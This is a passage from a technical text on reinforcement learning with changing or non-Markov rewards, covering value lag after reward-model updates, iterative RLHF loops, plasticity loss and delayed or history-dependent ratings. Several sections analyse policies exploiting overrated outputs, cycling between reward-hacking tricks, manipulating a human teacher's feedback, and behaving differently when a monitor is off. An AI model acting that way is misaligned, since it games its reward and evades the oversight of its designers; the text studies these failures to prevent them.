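Training targets change even when the reward is fixed, because a bootstrapped target contains the network's own changing estimates. The reward itself changes when the designer replaces the reward model on a schedule, for instance with one trained on new ratings from other households. It also changes in response to the agent if the designer retrains the reward model on the agent's latest behaviour. Developers of language models repeatedly update both their preference data and their reward models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a reward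 model that stays the same throughout training is the exception.

### How far the values lag behind

Suppose the designer replaces the reward model once and relabels the whole replay memory. Suppose also that the network fits its targets exactly between refreshes of the target network, so each refresh applies one exact Bellman update. Let e₀ be the largest gap between the present estimates and the optimal values for the new reward. Each update shrinks the gap to at most γ times its size, so after k refreshes:

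eₖ ≤ γᵏ e₀

Removing 90% of the error takes ln 0.1 / ln γ target-network refreshes, which is about 22 for γ = 0.9 and 229 for γ = 0.99. At one refresh every 2,500 steps, 229 refreshes take about 570,000 steps. Soft updates with τ = 0.005 multiply the error by 1 − τ(1 − γ) each step, so for γ = 0.99 they need about 46,000 steps if the main network keeps up. If the reward model changes every 20,000 steps, the agent would remove about 8% of the error between changes with hard updates and 63% with soft ones.

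The lag can change what the agent does. Suppose it chooses once between two rooms and then stays there. Room A has given a reward of 1 per step and room B gives 0.5, so with γ = 0.99 their values are 100 and 50. A new reward model then scores room A at 0. The estimate for room A falls to 99, then 98.01, and drops below 50 only after 69 refreshes. Until then, the agent keeps choosing room A. If the two actions had led to the same next state, as "work" and "loop" did, their values would have differed only in the immediate reward, and a single refresh would have corrected the ranking.

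Now let the reward drift by at most d between refreshes. The optimal values then move by at most d/(1 − γ) each time, which gives:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ γeₖ + d/(1 − γ)

The error settles at or below d/(1 − γ)², the level where the two sides balance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and d = 0.01, this bound is 1 at γ = 0.9, where values can range from 0 to 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative because it is 100 and values can only range from 0 to 100.

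A reward between 0 and 1 can't rise by 0.01 per refresh for more than 100 refreshes, so the error at γ = 0.99 never reaches that size, though it gets most of the way there. If the reward for staying in one state climbs from 0 to 1 over 100 refreshes, the estimate at the end is about 37, while the correct value is 100.

*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses a recursion of the same form, with a contraction and a perturbation, and proves that the expected error vanishes if the perturbations fade to zero. Learning can therefore converge when scheduled updates become smaller over time. *Distributed Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates an upper limit of 12,828 on the error of a fixed model of Chicago traffic when conditions change, and concludes that the agent has to track the changes. The limit does not establish this, because the actual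 error could be far below it.

A language model trained on one score per complete answer has no bootstrapped values, so a new reward model takes full effect in the next batch. The policy still needs many updates to unlearn the behavior it learned from the old reward model.

### When the policy shapes its own next reward

So far, the drift d has been a given number. If the designer retrains the reward model on the agent's outputs, d depends on how much the agent has changed, which itself depends on the reward. Suppose that a policy change of size x alters the next reward model by at most Lx, and that a reward change of size y alters the next policy by at most My. After one round, a small disturbance is then at most LM times its original size. It dies out if LM is below 1 and may grow if LM is above 1. Alternating the updates more slowly does not prevent this growth if each side still moves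 all the way to its best response.

There is still a good reason to retrain the reward model on the agent's outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. Training finds the version that best matches those preferences on the answers in its data, which usually come from the initial policy. Once the policy has changed, a different version would be a better match on its answers, and even unlimited data from the initial policy wouldn't be enough to find that version.

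Their own remedy needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy is likely to produce:

weight = [π(answer 1) π(answer 2)] / [π₀(answer 1) π₀(answer 2)]

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the initial one. If both answers in a pair have become ten times as likely, the pair gets 100 times the weight. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method produced better summaries and chatbot answers than standard methods. But their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and an answer missing from the old data gets no label, however likely it has become.

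New labels fill that gap, but they can also make the policy cycle between exploits. In an invented example, an honest answer has a true reward of 0.5, and every version of the reward model scores it correctly. Tricks A and B have a true reward of 0, but the model scores each of them 1 unless its training data include that trick. The policy starts with trick A. The designer retrains the reward model on only the latest outputs, the score for A drops to 0, and the policy switches to B. The next training set contains only B, so the score for A returns to 1 and the policy switches back. The true reward is 0 in every round. If the designer had kept the earlier data, both tricks would have scored 0 after two rounds, and the policy would have settled on the honest answer.

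Human preferences can make a policy cycle even when the labels contain no errors. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and use that policy to generate answers for the next round. Suppose people prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, each 80% of the time, and the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Against this policy's answers, B wins 71% of comparisons, A 50% and C 29%, so training favours B. Once B dominates, training favours C, and then A again. Chen and colleagues prove that such oscillations can persist when updates are aggressive and most comparisons come from the current policy. When preferences have a strong, consistent order, the same settings can instead concentrate the policy on extreme solutions. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

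### The 2026 analysis of alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Let θ be the policy's weights, φ*(θ) the reward model's weights after training on that policy's outputs, and J the proxy return minus a KL penalty. The full effect of a change in θ has two parts:

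dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

Standard methods such as PPO compute only the first part, as if the reward model would never change. The second part, which the paper calls parameter steering, is the effect of current outputs on later scores. If a method omits this part, the policy can exploit outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs can reinforce the errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse".

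An agent may behave better if it accounts for its influence on its own reward. Suppose the designer fits the reward model by least squares to correct ratings of the policy's outputs, with a free constant term and no regularisation. The model's errors on those outputs then average zero, so the average proxy reward equals the average true reward. A policy that anticipated the retraining would gain nothing from an overrated output, because retraining would remove the overrating before it counted.

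The argument holds only if the ratings are correct. If the rater misjudges hidden spills, the same foresight would lead the agent to maximise her ratings even when that involves hidden spills. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the related worry that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise.

Computing the steering term exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every weight in the reward model. The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), uses an approximation. For a reward model trained on squared error, it scores an output as:

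r̂ − c (r̂ − r) ‖∇r̂‖²

The gradient ∇r̂ measures how strongly training on this output would move its own score, and c sets the strength of the correction. With c = 0.2 and ‖∇r̂‖² = 2, an output with a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 1 gets a corrected reward of 5 − 0.2 × (5 − 1) × 2 = 3.4. It now ranks below an accurately scored output worth 4.

This version requires the true reward r. A second version replaces the unknown error with the change in the output's score at the last retraining. If retraining lowered the score from 6 to 5, the output was probably overrated, and the correction lowers the score further.

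In their main simulation, the policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and the true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. Each round added five new outputs, and the reward model trained on the latest 50. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Runs with five random seeds gave similar results.

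But FPO's formula included the true reward here, and an agent with access to the true reward could train on it directly. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for FPO as a remedy. Two simpler changes also worked without FPO. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping every past output in the training data brought the standard policy close to the peak. Enlarging the memory from 1 to 500 outputs did not reliably help, much as in the example with two tricks, where the result depended on whether the old trick was still in the data.

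Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round the model wrote eight answers to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest score. Afterwards another language model compared the trained versions' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness:

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
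| FPO with the true reward | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| FPO with score changes only | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The second row is the one relevant to practice, and its advantage is small (54.6% of the decided comparisons, one-sided p = 0.029). That p-value reflects variation between questions but not between training runs, which all used one random seed. The comparison also leaves out the model before training, so it can't show that standard training made the answers worse. The "true reward" was how predictable the text was under a frozen copy of the starting model, so part of the larger gain in the first row may come from staying close to that model, which a stronger KL penalty would also have achieved.

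The theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. This assumption failed at all 81 points tested in the ten-dimensional simulation. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact formula for most of these points.

### How often developers retrain in practice

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how quickly a proxy diverges from a better grader. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and used the same model to grade them and supply the reward. The much larger Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. They measured success as the share they recovered of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores would have brought.

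A fixed grader with a suitable prompt recovered 8% before the expert's scores began to fall. Rewriting the grader's instructions as the policy changed recovered up to 35%, but with little gain after the first rewrite. Retraining the grader on the expert's written assessments worked much better:

| Steps between retrainings | Expert assessments at the start | Expert assessments per retraining | Improvement recovered |
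| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 500 | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| 500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |

In a second task, writing plans for research experiments, retraining every 250 steps with 1,500 assessments was enough to recover everything.

The content of the feedback mattered more than when the grader was retrained. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as in the first row, regained its agreement with the expert at each retraining but lost it again within 200 steps. Ye and Benton also found that once a policy had begun to exploit the grader, it was hard to correct, which makes late retraining worse than early retraining. They ran each method only once or twice, and their results would not reveal a flaw that the expert model shares with the grader.

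In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), updating the reward model's final layer with labels built from its own earlier scores gave only a limited gain over leaving it unchanged. Adding information from the current policy to the reward model's inputs gave a larger gain.

Some developers retrain the policy as well. The periodic method that *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses as a comparison trains a new reward model and a new policy at the end of each period, both from their starting points and on all the data gathered so far. This removes behavior that the policy learned from an old reward model. Shorter periods work better but require more computation. With 4,000 batches of comparisons and a period of 400, the method trains ten times and processes 22,000 batches. Halving the period raises this to 42,000. The paper's own algorithm avoids the restarts by updating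 both models a little as each batch arrives.

### Loss of plasticity

A network trained for a long time on moving targets can lose plasticity, meaning it becomes slower to fit new targets even if they are no harder. This can happen even under a fixed reward, because the bootstrapped targets and the agent's data keep changing. The precise cause remains unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). Researchers often judge plasticity by the agent's performance, which many other faults can also lower.

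More specific signs come from inside the network. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links the loss of plasticity to growing weights, which shrink the effective size of each update, and to changes in the curvature of the loss function. If a layer's output is normalised, making its weights ten times larger leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient ten times smaller, so each update is 100 times smaller relative to the weights. A unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient at all.

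These signs suggest several remedies. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, and designers also use normalisation, which helps against divergence too. Raising the learning rate again can restore useful updates. A reset replaces some or all of the weights with fresh ones, and the agent relearns from its replay memory. *AltNet* describes an earlier method that keeps several networks and resets one at a time, so the agent always has a trained one to act with.

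Combining remedies for plasticity loss does not always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. The remedies made learning more robust in the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the observation noise. But resets with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Under the hardest conditions, instability in the bootstrapped updates did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity that these remedies address.

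Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. A fair comparison of two remedies for this loss therefore needs the same amount of randomness in both.

Language models can also stall or collapse in long runs. In *RLoop* (2025), the gradients of a standard run exploded after about 600 steps, and training collapsed at around 750. Periodically restarting from the original model, fine-tuned on a small set of good solutions, prevented this.

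Learning can also stall without a loss of plasticity. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that REINFORCE can need exponentially many steps even with a fixed, correct reward, exact gradients and a separate weight for each answer. The average reward rises while the best answer becomes so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the update. They address this by repeatedly resetting the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. When the reward is a proxy, keeping the initial model as the reference limits how far the policy can follow the proxy's errors, and the resets remove that limit.

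Resetting a value network also adds lag. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a fresh network that starts near zero can be wrong by 100, whereas a new reward model that differs from the old one by at most 0.05 changes the optimal values by at most 5. Resetting is worthwhile only if the old network now learns so slowly that it would take longer to correct the smaller error than a fresh network would take to correct the larger one.

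Direct evidence about changing rewards is scarce. Bordne and Biedenkapp varied noise, not the reward. Duan and colleagues allow for changing rewards in their definitions but changed only the physics in their experiments. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory of where plasticity loss comes from and a remedy called sample weight decay, but a designer can't learn from the theory how much plasticity her network loses when she replaces its reward model every few thousand steps. She can test this by relabeling a copy of the memory with the new reward model, training the old network and a fresh one on the same fixed targets, and comparing how many updates each needs to reach the same error.

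### Choosing a schedule

Theory on changing environments usually measures dynamic regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that always follows the best policy for the current reward. The guarantee depends on a variation budget B, the total amount of change over T steps. *Tracking Drift* (2026) relates its results to a budget of this kind for the whole decision process. Suppose an agent loses about √W over W steps under a fixed reward. If it restarts learning every W steps, it loses about T/√W to relearning and at most about WB to drift, ignoring constants. The sum is smallest when W is around (T/B)^(2/3), and the total loss is then on the order of T^(2/3)B^(1/3). For a million steps and a budget of 10, this gives a restart about every 2,200 steps and a loss of about 0.04 per step. With a budget of 1,000, the loss is about 0.2 per step. If B grows in proportion to T, the average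 loss does not approach zero. These results measure loss by the reward the agent receives, so an agent with low regret may be closely tracking a bad proxy. They also compare policies on one given sequence of rewards, whereas in a feedback loop a different policy would have produced a different sequence.

A designer therefore has to set the schedule largely by measurement:

1. Find the shortest useful interval. After one update of the reward model, log the value estimates for a fixed set of states and count the steps until they level off. An agent that learns from complete scores without bootstrapping has no such minimum.
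2. Find the longest safe interval by having experts score a sample of outputs at regular points. Ye and Benton used 100 outputs every 50 training steps in the runs where they rewrote the grader's prompt. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of 2.1, so a fall of 6 points is visible and a fall of 2 is not. Retrain before the point where expert scores started to fall in a trial run.
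3. If the longest safe interval is shorter than the shortest useful one, stop collecting experience after each update and train the value network on the relabelled memory until it catches up. This costs computation but no new feedback. Lowering γ also shortens the lag, at the price of a more short-sighted agent.
4. Label fresh outputs from the current policy and add them to the old comparisons. The loop in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, with a growing dataset of answers from successive policies. Don't let the old reward model's scores stand in for new labels.
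5. Remove accidental shifts. If the new model scores everything 0.5 higher, the values at γ = 0.99 have to climb by 50 for no benefit. Match the two models' average scores on a fixed reference set, and choose the level deliberately if episode length varies.
6. Test the new model on expert-labelled outputs from the current policy and from several earlier ones, since a model can correct the latest trick and forget the one before. Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 samples to measure the agreement cleanly. A positive correlation is no guarantee, because in some of their runs the expert's scores fell anyway.
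7. If expert scores have already fallen, go back to the last policy from before the fall and continue from there with the new reward model.
8. Run the plasticity test after every few updates. Reset or regularise the network only if it learns the new targets more slowly than a fresh one.

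## Rewards and observations that lack the Markov property

Sometimes the same action in the same state starts to earn a different reward, although nobody has changed the reward model. The reward may depend on an earlier event that the state does not record. In that case, the Markov property fails, and neither relabelling nor a better training schedule restores it.

### How a proxy breaks the property

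A task can be a Markov decision process under the true reward but not under the proxy. Suppose a robot either sweeps a room or skips it, then goes to the door, where the episode ends. The true reward is 1 for sweeping. The proxy is a score from the owner, who looks at the room only at the end and gives 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is not. The robot's state at that point is just "at the door", so the score depends on an earlier action that the state leaves out.

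Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, study tasks where the next state depends only on the present state and action, but a reward arrives once per interval and can depend on everything the agent did during it. Their example is traffic lights, where the average journey time is known only after the cars have got through. A language model that receives one score per complete answer does not have this problem, because its state is the whole text so far.

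Rater fatigue causes a different kind of dependence. Someone who has just read twenty long answers may mark the next one more harshly. If the agent's state contains only the current prompt, it omits the agent's earlier answers, which can affect the mark.

The monitored decision process described earlier is Markov only if the state includes the monitor's state. In the grid task with a button, the agent lost 0.2 for every step with monitoring on. If it couldn't observe whether monitoring was on, the situation would look the same whether or not it had pressed the button, so the targets for both actions would contain the same estimate of future reward. The agent would learn almost no penalty for switching the monitor on and would attribute the later losses to ordinary moves.

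### The update with lost history

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, warn that Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge if the agent treats incomplete observations as states. They write that Q-learning handles small violations of the Markov property well but can oscillate in some simple environments. Later theory shows that the estimates converge if the policy that collects the data stays fixed.

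Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, work with an "agent state" s, which the agent computes at each step from the previous agent state, its action and the new observation. It could be the latest observation, the last four frames or the memory of a recurrent network. They split the Q-learning update into three parts:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ usual term + offset + noise ]

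The usual term is the one from an ordinary Markov decision process:

r̄(s, a) + γ Σ q(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r̄ is the average reward and q gives the transition frequencies. Both are averages over all the histories that lead to s while the agent collects data. The offset is the error from using these averages in place of the full history:

[ E(r | history) − r̄(s, a) ] + γ [ E(maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | history) − Σ q(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

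The noise is whatever even the full history could not have predicted.

If γ = 0 and an action gives a reward of 1 after 80% of histories and 0 after the rest, then r̄ is 0.8. The offset is 0.2 when the reward is 1 and −0.8 when it is 0, so its average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Chandak and colleagues show that the offset always averages zero in the long run, so the estimates converge to the values at which the usual term is zero.

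Unlike ordinary noise, the offset can keep the same sign for a long time. If the first kind of history lasts for 50 updates with η = 0.1, an estimate of 0.8 rises to within about 0.001 of 1, then falls towards 0 when the second kind begins. The paper's bounds on the error after a finite number of steps are therefore weaker than those for a Markov task.

### Conditions for convergence, and what the limit means

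The proof by Chandak and colleagues requires Robbins–Monro learning rates and a stationary, ergodic stream of observations and actions. Ergodic means that long-run averages converge to the same values in every run. In each agent state, the agent must also choose every action a positive fraction of the time over the long run.

Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, drop the requirement of stationarity. They use a learning rate of 1/(1 + n), where n counts the visits to a state-action pair, and ask for three things:

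- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the average observed reward settles at some value R*(s, a).
- For each state and action, the frequencies of the next states settle at some probabilities P*(s′ | s, a).

The estimates then converge with probability 1 to the optimal Q-function of the Markov decision process with rewards R* and transitions P*. Because R* and P* depend on the policy that collects the data, the long-run averages under that policy must converge. In a Markov task, the policy can change in any way as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

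Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, write this dependence out. Let x be the hidden state of the environment and μ the policy that collects the data. The learned values belong to a decision process with the reward:

R_μ(s, a) = Σ R(x, a) P_μ(x | s)

The sum is over the hidden states x, and P_μ(x | s) is how often the hidden state is x when the agent state is s under policy μ. The same weights determine the transitions.

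Kara and Yüksel illustrate the limit with a machine that breaks down. A fault stops a working machine at the next step and makes any repair fail. A fault persists to the next step with probability 0.6, and a new one appears with probability 0.1. The agent sees whether the machine is working but not whether there is a fault. The penalty is 1 for each repair and 1.5 for each step with a broken machine. The discount factor is 0.7.

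If the agent explores by repairing at random half the time, it learns the values of a machine on which repairs succeed 53% of the time. The same equations give 73% for an agent that repairs on 10% of steps and 42% for one that repairs on 90%. Frequent repairs quickly fix the machines without a fault, so most of those still broken have a fault that would make another repair fail. All three agents would converge, but to values that reflect different success rates.

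The agent that repairs half the time learns to repair a broken machine at once, at a discounted cost of about 1.66. If its state also includes whether the machine was working one step earlier, it learns to wait a step after a breakdown, and the cost falls to 1.59. Waiting a step raises the chance that a repair works from 40% to 60%. The longer state still isn't Markov, so adding more history could help.

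Chandak and colleagues bound the gap between the learned values and the best values for an agent that uses the full history. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, after any history, the agent state predicts the next observation almost as well as the full history does, with a total variation distance of at most ε between the two predictions. The values then differ by at most:

ε / (1 − γ)²

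With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1, while values can reach 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100, which is also the largest possible value, so it restricts nothing. Kara and Yüksel object that a condition on every possible history is too strict for most partially observed tasks, where predictions from a short memory are good on average but not always.

### Problems in which the data-collecting policy does not matter

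*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) describes a class of history-dependent problems in which Q-learning still finds the optimal values. In these problems, called "Q-uniform" decision processes, the reward and the next state may depend on history, but the optimal value of each action depends only on the current state.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a sale brings in either 9 at once or 10 at the next step, depending on the customer's history, which the state omits. The next state shows whether a payment is due. Both kinds of sale are worth 9, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy that leads to more sales with late payment changes the average immediate reward and the transition frequencies, but the learned value of a sale is still 9 because both kinds are worth the same.

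The broken machine is not Q-uniform, because a repair is worth more after some histories than after others. Designers can rarely check this condition beforehand, because it concerns the optimal values they are trying to learn. When γ = 0, the condition also gives no extra freedom, since the expected reward itself must then be the same after every history.

### When the greedy choice changes the data

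The convergence theorems assume that the agent's data-collecting policy does not respond to its estimates. In practice, it usually does.

Suppose an agent writes either a long or a short answer, and a rater who is either fresh or tired marks it. A long answer gets a mark of 1 if the rater is fresh and 0 if the rater is tired, while a short answer always gets 0.6. The rater is fresh with probability 0.8 after marking a short answer and 0.5 after marking a long one. The agent cannot observe whether the rater is fresh or tired, and the discount factor γ is 0, so only the immediate mark counts.

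When the agent usually chooses B, X occurs 80% of the time. Occasional long answers (A) then average 0.8, which is higher than B's 0.6, so the greedy choice becomes A. Once the agent usually chooses A, X occurs only 50% of the time, the estimate for A falls to 0.5, and the greedy choice returns to B. If the agent keeps each policy until its estimates have settled, this cycle never ends. If it reconsiders after every update, the choice still keeps switching, but too quickly for the estimate for A to reach 0.8 or 0.5, so the estimate stays around 0.6.

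If the agent writes a long answer with probability p at each step, regardless of the past, a long answer averages 0.8 − 0.3p. This gives the following average marks:

| Policy | Average mark |
| --- | --- |
| Always long | 0.5 |
| Always short | 0.6 |
| Long with probability 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Long with probability 1/3 | 0.63 |
| Long and short alternately | 0.7 |

A random policy can therefore beat both deterministic policies, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process the best deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. Sinha and colleagues see this as an advantage of regularised Q-learning, which adds a term to the reward that keeps the policy random. They prove that regularised Q-learning converges when the policy that collects the data is fixed.

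*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) examines similar oscillations in agents that act greedily on approximate values. Methods whose policy changes smoothly with the estimates tend to settle on an intermediate random policy instead. Suppose the agent above chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−10(Q(A) − 0.6))) and keeps its estimates up to date. It settles at choosing A 57% of the time, with an average mark of 0.62. This removes the cycle, but choosing A with probability 1/3 would still give a higher average mark.

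If the policy is smooth, at least one such resting point exists, but there may be several. Suppose the rater grows to like long answers, so that she is in state X 80% of the time if the agent's habit is A and 50% if it is B. An agent with habit A estimates A's reward at 0.8 and keeps choosing it. An agent with habit B estimates A's reward at 0.5, so it stays with B, which earns 0.6. Both runs look stable, and only the starting habit determines which one the designer gets. An almost greedy policy has the same two resting points.

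### How replay hides the cycle

A replay memory mixes transitions from both phases of the cycle. If half of the stored long answers come from each phase, the estimate for A is (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. This is above 0.6, so the agent writes long answers and receives a reward of 0.5.

The new long answers slowly pull the estimate down until it passes 0.6 and the choice flips. With a memory of a million transitions, this can take so long that the run ends first, and the plot of the value estimates looks like convergence. In a longer run, the estimate stays close to 0.6, where a third of the stored long answers come from the phase with short ones:

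1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.6

This is the reward for B. If the reward for B were 0.7, the estimate for A would stay near 0.7, although nothing about A had changed. The damped estimate is where the agent is indifferent, not the value of A under either habit.

Han and colleagues identify the same bias when scores are delayed. If the sweeping robot's memory holds episodes from several policies, and the robot swept in 70% of those episodes, the learned value of arriving at the door is 0.7, even if the current policy always sweeps.

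Removing the old episodes would correct that number but not the robot's choice. Sweeping and skipping both lead to the door, so both have the target 0 + γ × 0.7, and the two targets would still be equal if all the data came from the current policy. Han and colleagues call this fixed-point bias. A Monte Carlo update avoids it here because it uses the complete return, which is γ after sweeping and 0 after skipping, but the agent has to collect these returns with its current policy.

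### Deciding what to repair

Most fixes add the missing information to the agent's state. This is right when the hidden condition is part of the task, as with the faulty machine, but it can be wrong when the condition is part of the measurement.

Suppose that the true reward is 1 for a long answer and 0.6 for a short one, whether or not the rater is tired. An agent that remembers its last answer learns to alternate between long and short answers, which raises its average mark to 0.7. Its average true reward is 0.8, but it would be 1 if the agent always wrote long answers. The memory lets the agent adapt to the rater's tiredness, which the designer never wanted to affect its answers.

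In this case she should correct the reward. She can log how long the rater has been working, give that to the reward model as an input, and then score every answer as if the rater were fresh. This works if the reward model has learned the effect of tiredness accurately. Shorter shifts would reduce the effect by making raters less tired. Sending answers to raters in random order from a pool shared with other work would make the raters' tiredness nearly independent of what this agent wrote, so its effect would be closer to random error.

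### Stacking recent observations

If the hidden condition does belong to the task, the simplest fix is to give the agent a window of recent observations and actions, like the four frames in DQN. In the example with A and B, the last action is enough. A is worth 0.8 after a short answer and 0.5 after a long one, so the agent alternates and its estimates stop changing.

The number of states grows quickly with the length of the window. With ten possible observations and four actions, the present observation alone gives ten states, while adding the previous three observations and actions gives 10⁴ × 4³ = 640,000. The agent will visit most of these rarely or never. A neural network doesn't need a table entry for each state, but it still has to learn which parts of the window matter.

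Kara and Yüksel give a guarantee for Q-learning with a window of N past steps. If no single cost exceeds C, the expected loss compared with the best policy that uses the full history is at most:

2C / (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Lₔ, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …, with Lₔ evaluated at step t

L measures how much an estimate of the hidden state made from the window still depends on beliefs held before the window began. If L is always at most 0.01, with C = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 × 0.01/0.1² = 2, compared with a maximum total cost of 10. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many observations and actions, that the data-collecting policy has stable long-run averages, and that every observation is possible in every hidden state.

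L is small when recent observations make older ones irrelevant, and large when the agent needs a clue it saw only once, long ago. If a robot hears the room number at the start and then walks for 100 steps, a window of the last 20 observations no longer contains that number.

### Recurrent memory, trained or frozen

A recurrent network keeps a hidden vector that it updates with each observation, so it can retain useful information for longer without storing every observation in between. Designers usually train the network together with the policy or Q-function, which adds many weights and changes how the agent represents its state during training.

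Chandak and colleagues train the memory to predict the next observation. Their agent alternates between improving these predictions and training a DQN on the resulting state. It learned to balance the pole in CartPole without seeing velocities and solved two other tasks in which a DQN on raw observations learned little. They show only one run of each agent per task.

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (October 2026), Wang, He and Jin tested whether the recurrent part of the network needs training. They set its weights at random, froze them, and trained only the layers around it. They used two common designs, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the simpler linear recurrent unit (LRU). Freezing reduced the number of trainable weights by between 47% and 70%.

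In their recall test, the agent saw one bit at the start and had to report it after a delay. The trained LRU always succeeded with delays of up to 512 steps and the frozen one with up to 256. Both versions of the GRU managed 128. The average returns on the control tasks were:

| Tasks | Memory | Trained | Frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 memory tasks with numerical observations | LRU | 0.458 | 0.464 |
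| 18 memory tasks with numerical observations | GRU | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| 7 robot tasks with positions or velocities hidden | LRU | 831.9 | 791.8 |
| 7 robot tasks with positions or velocities hidden | GRU | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| 4 games with image observations | LRU | 0.624 | 0.694 |
| 4 games with image observations | GRU | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The frozen networks achieved at least 89% of the trained networks' returns and sometimes slightly exceeded them. The layers after each recurrent unit were still trained, and freezing them too reduced the frozen LRU's return on the 18 tasks from 0.464 to 0.392.

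Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of benchmarks and baselines. They also cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks, so such agents may also fail when the reward depends on how many answers a rater has read. Wang and colleagues' own tasks hid parts of the observation but kept the reward correct, so the results don't show how well either kind of memory works with a history-dependent proxy.

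A frozen memory network with a fixed input has a theoretical advantage because it meets one assumption of the convergence results of Sinha and colleagues, that the rule for updating the agent state is fixed in advance. Training the network breaks this assumption because it changes what each state means. The results also require finitely many agent states and a table of values, which neither frozen nor trained networks have. Freezing saves training effort but not computation during use, since the agent still runs the whole network at every step.

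### Adding the monitor's state or the interval so far

When the designer knows what information the state is missing, she can add only that information. A flag for whether the monitor is on only doubles the number of states. With this flag, pressing the button in the grid leads to a visibly different state, and the agent can learn how much monitoring reduces its reward.

The flag also lets the agent behave differently when nobody is watching, which does harm if it treats missing rewards as 0.

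For delayed scores, Han and colleagues define the Q-function over everything that has happened since the interval began. In the sweeping example, the value at the door is 1 after sweeping and 0 after skipping. They prove that if the Q-function is stored in a table and every possible sequence appears in the memory, it is the unique fixed point of its update, whatever mixture of policies filled the memory. But a network that learns this Q-function has to process long sequences.

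To make this easier, they split the value into two parts:

Q(interval so far) = H(earlier steps) + C(present state and action)

The policy update uses only C, which reduces its noise. The policy sees the present state and the number of steps since the interval began, but not the earlier actions. Leaving those out relies on a condition called past-invariance, under which the earlier part of an interval never changes which continuation is better. A sum of separate step rewards satisfies this condition, but ratings from someone who gets tired do not, because a long answer is the better continuation after a short answer and the worse one after a long answer.

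These methods were tested on simulated robots that received the sum of the usual rewards only once every 15 to 20 steps. Over seven runs per method, a recurrent version of the new Q-function already outperformed a standard off-policy algorithm on many of the tasks, and the split version had less noisy policy updates.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached. It has a small set of stages, rules for which event leads from one stage to the next, and a reward for each move. For the café's loyalty card, the stages are the stamp counts from 0 to 9. Buying a coffee at stages 0 to 8 leads to the next stage, and buying one at stage 9 earns the free coffee and leads back to stage 0.

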